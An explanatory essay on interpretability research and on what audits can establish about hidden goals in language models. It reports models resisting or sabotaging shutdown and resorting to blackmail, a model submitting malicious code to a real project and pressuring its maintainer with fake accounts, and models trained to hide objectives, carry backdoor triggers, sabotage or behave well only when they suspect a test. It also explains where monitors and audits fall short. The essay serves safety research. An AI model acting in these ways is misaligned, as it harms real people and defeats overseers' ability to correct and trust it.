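*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looks for a goal in a fairly small network that solves mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on mazes where a piece of cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

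Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner at some junction. It went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted 82.4% of the choices, so the layout partly determined the choice.

One of those distances was the straight line from the junction to the cheese. Even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps, the network was more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was shorter. That would be odd for someone who simply wanted the cheese, since they would care about how far they had to walk.

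About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases. When the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. Two different cheese locations often require the same move, which partly explains why the first figure was not higher.

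Raising just one of the 32,768 activations could also send the network towards a different part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, the researchers took the probability of each move along the direct route to a target and calculated the geometric mean:

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

In small mazes, the probability of each move along the route to the target averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The difference compounds with each move. Over ten moves, a probability of 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of following the whole route, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were especially hard to reach.

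These channels represent where the cheese is, which in everyday terms is more like a belief than a desire. Editing them changes where the network would go if it went for the cheese, but not whether it does. The edited network sometimes did not go to its new target, just as the original network sometimes did not go to the cheese.

The results fit a collection of tendencies better than a single goal. A single goal would be more plausible if the network had headed for the cheese wherever it was, or if one edit could have sent it to any square. The idea that the network has two goals and pursues whichever is easier to reach, as people often do, doesn't explain why the straight-line distance matters so much.

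### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examined how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because the model writes one token at a time, it could instead have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

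When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense. The planned word therefore affected the words leading up to it as well as the last one.

This is quite close to the everyday idea of a goal, since the model represents an end in advance and adapts its means to reach it. But the end lasts for only one line, so the experiment best supports the view that models work out ends afresh as they plan. There would have been little reason to speak of a plan if the "rabbit" features had only become active just before the last word. If they had stayed active in later conversations and kept steering the model towards rabbits, they would have looked more like a lasting goal.

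The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may have written the others without planning, or the learned features may have failed to capture the plan. Even for a task as narrow as rhyming, one clear example doesn't show what the model usually does.

### A bad character learned from bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without saying so. The model then began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

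A goal of writing insecure code wouldn't explain the model's hostile remarks about humanity, because those remarks don't make code less secure. A change of character explains them better, because training a model on insecure code that users asked for doesn't produce them.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training of this kind. One feature that had become more active responded, in ordinary text, mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. They called it the "toxic persona" feature.

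To test whether the feature affected behaviour, the researchers steered the original model towards it, and the model began to give misaligned answers. When they steered misaligned models away from it, those models gave fewer such answers. These results suggest that the feature contributed to the misalignment and wasn't just a by-product of the training. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, so the misalignment wasn't deeply entrenched.

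This is the best support so far for the idea that what looks like a goal can be a trait of a character. The feature affects answers on many topics but doesn't seem to represent any particular goal. If the trained model had written insecure code but otherwise behaved normally, a narrow habit would have been enough to explain it.

Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. This version gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could test the model at length and conclude that its character was fine.

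### What looked like a wish to survive

Also in 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through mathematics problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

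In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were just trying to finish the problems, although this looks like self-preservation. The team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed its instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown message.

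| Version | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, which comes only after the model has finished | 100% |

The 7% makes the model look more defiant than it was, because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, including saving its answers or submitting them early. More worryingly, in some of the remaining 16% of runs with the simple warning, the model tried to rename the shutdown script or stop it from running. In the runs where it failed to comply, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or avoid losing its work.

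The third version also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, since it had sometimes stopped doing anything to accept the shutdown. So the rise to 100% may not be due entirely to the clearer priority. Still, the same instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

The last two versions are the most informative. If Gemini strongly valued its own survival, it should have resisted shutdown when told that it would be wiped, and also after it had finished the problems. It did neither. The results fit the view that the model infers a goal from its instructions, and that avoiding shutdown was briefly a means to that goal. But a model with a mild wish to survive and a much stronger tendency to follow instructions would have behaved the same way.

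The model may also not have believed that the shutdown was real. In 89% of the runs where it didn't comply with the simple warning, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One reader objected that the warning was clear enough, since a student told to hand over a pen if asked wouldn't hide it. The team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because players expect strange announcements to be part of the puzzle.

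Another reader thought the team had explained away the wrong thing, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics is reasoning in just the way people have worried about. This reader argued that being shut down gets in the way of almost any task, so a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive if it can work out the value of surviving each time. The team replied that a prompt can also limit the goal it sets, whereas a goal that the model carries from one context to another might override such limits.

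How reassuring that reply is depends on how reliably models follow instructions. In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's reasoning models often failed to comply even when an instruction put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment, and they worked less well than the team's own instructions, which meant much the same thing. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, the models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

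Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the goal a model pursues. This is evidence against a strong, stable drive to survive, and it makes it hard to say exactly what the model's goal is.

The study doesn't explain every case of resistance. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the only threat was replacement by a model with the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Removing the assigned goal made the test better at detecting a wish to survive, but it didn't separate the three suspected causes.

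### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in an exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

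In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, and it might simply have mistakenly believed this. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) returned to the point just before the model submitted the code. To the summary of its earlier work, they added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and in others they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

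After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs.

So a false belief can't be the whole explanation, at least if the model's answers show what it believes. The drop from 25 runs to 3 suggests that an explicit prohibition affected the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would be hurt did. Explicit priorities also changed behaviour in the shutdown experiments. But it is still a bad result that the model attacked in three runs after being told directly not to.

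The models answered these questions in separate runs from the ones in which they attacked. Being asked about harm may have led them to consider it when they otherwise would not have. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The results also depended on which question the researchers asked. Six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

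### Whether the reasoning served the task

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, which means reaching conclusions because they are convenient. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such files. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

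All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than some less capable models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. But the maintainer was a real person, and people looking for bad arguments will find more of them for a false conclusion than for a true one. A useful follow-up would repeat the test with a simulated target, where recognising the simulation would make the task harder. If the model then argued that the target was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

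The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the others. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason given in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle. For Opus 5, another Anthropic model, the main reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

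Within one exercise, Mythos 5 behaved much as people would ordinarily expect something with a goal to behave. It kept aiming at the same result and looked for other routes when one failed. But the goal came from its instructions, so these tests can't show that the model would pursue it anywhere else. If it had attacked people when doing so didn't help with the task, a wish to do harm would have been a more plausible explanation.

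The mismatch between the model's answers and its actions is better evidence for tendencies triggered by context. The judgement the model gave when asked directly didn't control its behaviour during a long, difficult task. If the attacks had become rarer as the model's answers changed, the simplest explanation would have been a stable aim of avoiding harm, combined with a false belief about who was real. People also do things they know are wrong and make excuses for them, so this mismatch alone doesn't make the model unlike a person. It does mean that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict what it will do during a long task.

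The investigation relied on what the models did and wrote, and didn't identify any part of Mythos 5 that represented its goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could adopt a goal and leave no sign of it in the text, so looking inside the network may become more necessary.

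### How far training in good character carries over

If a model's good behaviour came from a single goal, such as avoiding harm, training that strengthened the goal in one setting should improve the model's behaviour in others. Training that improved the character the model plays should have the same effect. If good behaviour is instead a collection of tendencies, each setting might need its own training.

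Lindsey reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, hard tasks. They couldn't test this explanation because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

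In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehaviour then fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas in which they had to act themselves. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

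In contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. This training seems to have produced a tendency tied to one kind of situation. If all the training methods had failed in this way, there would be little reason to think training had changed anything as general as a character.

The success of training on advice and stories is easier to explain if training can change Claude's character as a whole, because giving advice is different from acting, and a story about another AI doesn't show Claude how to handle a particular test. A lasting everyday goal would also explain the improvement, but the stories give some reason to prefer the character explanation, since they mainly show what a good AI is like.

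These findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of training and different tests. They leave open whether training on advice would have prevented anything like the AISI incident. Mythos 5 could often recognise that an attack was wrong, so a model could become a very good adviser and still have the same problem. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on advice and another on examples of long tasks, then give both long tasks of an unfamiliar kind.

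The test would also have to be hard to recognise as a test. In AISI's simulated exercises, newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. They may have acquired better aims, or a tendency to behave well when they suspect a test, and the exercises can't show which.

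## What an audit of goals can establish

Nobody knows for certain what goals Mythos 5 has, if any, so nobody can check whether an audit of it reached the right answer. To find out how well audits work, researchers give a model a goal, train it to hide the goal, and see whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it.

### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The goal they chose concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training in place of human judges. Reward models have flaws, and a language model whose only goal was a high score would exploit them.

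*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which had two stages. The model first read invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. This fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and some were dangerous, such as disliking telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

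The other five preferences served as a test, because a model that had only picked up 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, and their model exploited preferences it had only read about. It generalised less well when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring replies, without showing it low-scoring ones. What the model learned is closer to an everyday goal than anything in the maze network, because one aim led to behaviour that nobody had trained. The model could still have learned something narrower than a wish for high scores, such as a tendency to do whatever the Oxford paper describes.

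Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the original model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts whose responses revealed it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the objective.

Some of those prompts worked because the researchers had trained only the assistant to keep the secret. A language model can also write the user's next message, or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and Treutlein's team found that the user messages revealed something about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples, and the third-person texts did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero once the researchers had trained the model to resist interrogation. Before that training, when a user asked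 why it had also given a percentage as odds, the model attributed this to biased reward models and mentioned the Oxford study. Afterwards it answered that it found this way of expressing probabilities helpful.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined their model with an autoencoder trained without the invented documents. One of its features was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, so it seems to connect these habits with their source. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who relied on a label written for the original model could easily have overlooked it. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they don't know whether the feature would have led a team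 to the answer.

### Putting an activation into words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. If $R(z)$ is its attempt, training reduces the average squared error

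$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by comparing its attempt with the right answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It tries several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

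where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error $L$ does not require the text to make sense, so the two parts could develop a private code. Some early experiments did produce garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal text. The descriptions are readable because of how training started, and they may inherit some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about what models think.

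The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. If the verbaliser had encoded information in its choice of words, translating the descriptions into French should have removed most of it.

### From a description to a prediction

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers guessed that the model had trained on examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They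 searched the training data and found such examples.

An auditor should use a label to form a hypothesis that can be checked independently. Here, the descriptions suggested a cause, which implied that certain documents existed, and the researchers could look for those documents without relying on the NLA. A description that merely sounded right would not have helped them find the documents.

The researchers could also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model by the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered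 in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention any particular number, it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the behaviour itself through Anthropic's public service.

A similar edit, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a rhyming couplet, worked only about half the time. Some of the resulting lines were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

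### Invented details

NLA descriptions can also include false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims like this and check them against the text. The descriptions contained a substantial number of false claims, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the passage.

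True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

These checks all concern what a passage contains, which anyone can look up. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked against a text. The error rate for such claims might be lower or much higher.

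Researchers studied whether Opus 4.6 knew that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On ordinary coding sessions this happened in 2 of 50 cases, and in both the user was designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Noqta, a technology site, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding behaviour and 26% for a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for conversations with real users.

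Rewriting the tests to seem more realistic generally lowered the share of replies flagged for test awareness, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved that share in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion. The percentages mean little, though, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If a grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of replies by mistake, since it checks 50 descriptions per reply. On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in its own writing, because few of the 50 sampled tokens came from the passage where the model expressed it.

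### How well an auditor does with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Haiku model with the hidden objective and had an AI agent investigate it. They based the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model didn't know about the 2025 experiment. The agent could talk to the Haiku model and, depending on the version of the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting the known biases of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

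Agents with an NLA sometimes found the model's hidden motivation without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that connected the chocolate with known reward model biases. According to Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives, so they still failed in at least 85% of investigations.

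Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. One had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the evidence the agents reported from autoencoders never included the idea that connected the habits. In earlier work at Anthropic, automated auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder trained on the documents may have served mainly as a way to search for text that revealed the goal.

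The NLA had two advantages that a real auditor might lack. First, its verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When it named the study, the name could have come partly from what it had already learned, as well as from the activation. The name is still a useful lead for an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the suspect model was representing at that moment. Second, the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. An NLA from a later layer often described individual habits but never the reason for them.

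The agents could do worse when they had more data to search. Agents that could search only the pre-training data, which contained the invented documents, typically searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost at once. Agents that could also search the post-training data did less well, because they wrongly assumed the problem had started there and spent their time searching it.

### What gets lost in translation

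Because an NLA can use whole sentences rather than the single tokens of the J-lens, it can describe a plan or a suspicion that has no one-word name. But an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the reconstruction from the text misses 20–40% of the variance. Some of that may be noise, and some may be information that the verbaliser can't put into words.

The paraphrase and translation tests don't help here, because they examine only what the verbaliser put into words. If a model represented an aim in a way that English couldn't describe well, the verbaliser could leave it out and still describe everything else clearly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. A model might be unable to state its own trigger even though other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative, and it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits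 so far. But they can check only the audits where somebody first wrote the hidden goal down in English.

The verbaliser can also make a strange process sound ordinary. It is a language model that learned to write plausible summaries, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It can't show the shape of a representation or the steps of a calculation. A description of Claude's character count might correctly state that a line is nearly full without revealing the twisting curve that the model uses to work this out.

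An auditor can look for what the words leave out by running the model on the reconstruction $R(z)$ in place of the real activation $h$. If some harmful behaviour disappears, its cause may lie in the leftover part, $h - R(z)$. But any damage to an activation can disrupt behaviour, so the comparison needs a control, such as adding random errors of the same size to $h$. If the behaviour persists despite those errors, the auditor has good reason to study the leftover part, even without being able to name anything in it.

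The computation required limits how thoroughly anyone can do this. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and its developers find it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Programmers reviewing an update to a million lines of code use a tool that shows which lines have changed, perhaps 50, so they don't have to reread the rest. Anthropic has described applying the same idea to neural networks. An auditor who has copies of a model from before and after some training can ask what the training changed without first deciding which concepts to look for.

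In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied, one neuron at a time, models that extra training had given backdoors, general misalignment or a preference absorbed through subliminal learning. They used the changed neurons to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. This helps with backdoors because the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. They also found that the extra training reuses functions the neurons already had. If that holds generally, what a neuron did before the extra training will often be a good guide to what it does afterwards.

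Shone and Dunlap's study of "unlearning" shows how a test of behaviour can mislead. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous material, and they usually judge success by whether the model can still answer questions about that material. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and those that generalised best appeared to work rather like a backdoor. A model with hidden knowledge would pass a test of what it knows while keeping the facts in its weights.

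However, results on planted behaviours may be too encouraging. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A goal that emerged gradually during varied training might leave no such trace. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this through variety. Its benchmark contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, some subtle and some obvious. The researchers used several training methods, but they still chose and planted every behaviour themselves.

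Comparing versions of a model also requires an earlier version without the problem. If a tendency arose in pre-training, both versions will have it, and the comparison won't show it.

### Why two leading teams changed course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that the detectors hadn't been trained on. Ordinary probes did this better than detectors built from autoencoder features. An autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts a model really uses, so the autoencoder-based detectors should have handled unfamiliar messages well. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority.

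In December 2025 the same team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would work directly on safety problems, measuring its progress on tasks with a checkable result. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and interpretability researchers didn't need a complete account of the network to suppress that recognition and see how the model behaved without it. The team's study of shutdown resistance took a similarly pragmatic approach, relying on changes to the instructions.

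Anthropic's team made a similar change during 2026. For most of its history it had tried to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In an update on 3 December, Lindsey said the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into writing. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Meanwhile, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behaviour needed explaining.

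The other reason was that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. This is true of Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already checks models in use with monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

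Both teams now try to answer questions about particular behaviours rather than explain the whole model, but neither has concluded that networks lack understandable mechanisms.

### The case against explaining mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a stronger argument in a 2025 essay, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They think years of searching for mechanisms have produced little because of the nature of neural networks. People study weather and minds mostly through large-scale patterns, since nobody could follow every molecule or brain cell. A person can only understand a short explanation, and a large model may not have one at the level of its parts.

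A model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a book describing the model would have to summarise more than 300,000 times its own length. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, finding patterns across the whole network that correspond to things like honesty, and learning to read and control those patterns.

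The DeepMind team argues that interpretability can be useful without nearly complete understanding of a model. An auditor usually wants to know why a model did one thing, and the explanation can be short even when the model as a whole has no short explanation. For example, Llama's calculation of the month six months after August depends heavily on 28 neurons. Researchers also understood Claude's line-breaking mechanism well enough to design an input that disrupted it, although they had explained only a tiny part of the model.

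A top-down approach is difficult because somebody has to choose which large-scale patterns to look for. Probes for truth that worked across several subjects did little better than chance when a model was flattering a user. A researcher who looks for honesty as people understand it may get confident results that measure something slightly different.

The DeepMind team's answer works well for an auditor who wants to explain something a model has done. It works much less well for showing that a model has no hidden goal, because a short explanation of one behaviour doesn't rule out a different mechanism elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott have the stronger argument on this point, since ruling out every hidden goal would take something like the complete account that they think nobody will get.

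### What a clean result is worth

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's concepts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. An audit detects such a goal 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of models without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the goal, and the audit misses 10 of them. It correctly clears 891 of the other 900. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 901 chance, or about 1.1%, of having the goal.

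Now suppose that the auditor's concepts cover only 60% of the ways a network could represent the goal. The audit still detects 90% of the goals it can recognise, but it misses all the others. With a prior chance $p$, coverage $c$, sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, the chance that a model which passes has the goal is

$$\Pr(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1 - cs)}{p(1 - cs) + (1 - p)(1 - f)}.$$

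The audit now misses 46 of the 100 models with the goal, so the chance is 46 in 937, or about 4.9%.

| Coverage of the auditor's concepts | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 86% |

When an auditor's set of concepts is incomplete, a clean result is more than four times as risky, while the meaning of an alarm hardly changes. The auditor can still be right about what they find but should be much more careful about what they conclude from finding nothing.

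The 60% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. An auditor can't estimate it by planting goals that people have already described, since those are the goals most likely to fit the auditor's concepts. The 90% is also generous by current standards. If an audit found hidden goals 15% of the time, as the best NLA agents did, a clean result would reduce the chance from 10% to 8.7%.

Repeating the audit with the same concepts adds little evidence. Both audits would miss the same 40% of cases, so even if their other errors are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 4.9% to 4.4%. If the second audit also missed 40% of cases, but independently of the first, a clean result would lower the chance to 2.3%.

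Current tools share blind spots because they rely on language models. Language models write the labels for autoencoder features and the descriptions of neurons, and an NLA is a pair of language models. If all three miss something, it may be because no available word describes it. An auditor would learn more by combining one of them with a method that doesn't depend on labels than by using all three. Such methods include comparing weights before and after training, searching the training data, and changing a situation to see how the model's behavior changes.

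An audit also needs to cover the different situations in which a model might be used. Anthropic researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, but did not train them to avoid detection. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not otherwise, so an auditor who tested them only as an ordinary customer would have seen little wrong.

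When an audit raises an alarm, the auditor has a specific claim to test, such as that the model adds chocolate to recipes because it expects a higher score. The auditor can check whether the behaviour stops when the model learns that graders dislike chocolate, and whether the same internal state appears with a preference the auditor hasn't tried yet. If these predictions hold, the auditor has found something that matters for behaviour, whether or not "goal" is the best word for it. After a clean result there is no such claim to test, so the auditor has to report which situations and methods the audit covered, how much activity it left unexplained, and how often the same procedure finds goals that other people have hidden.
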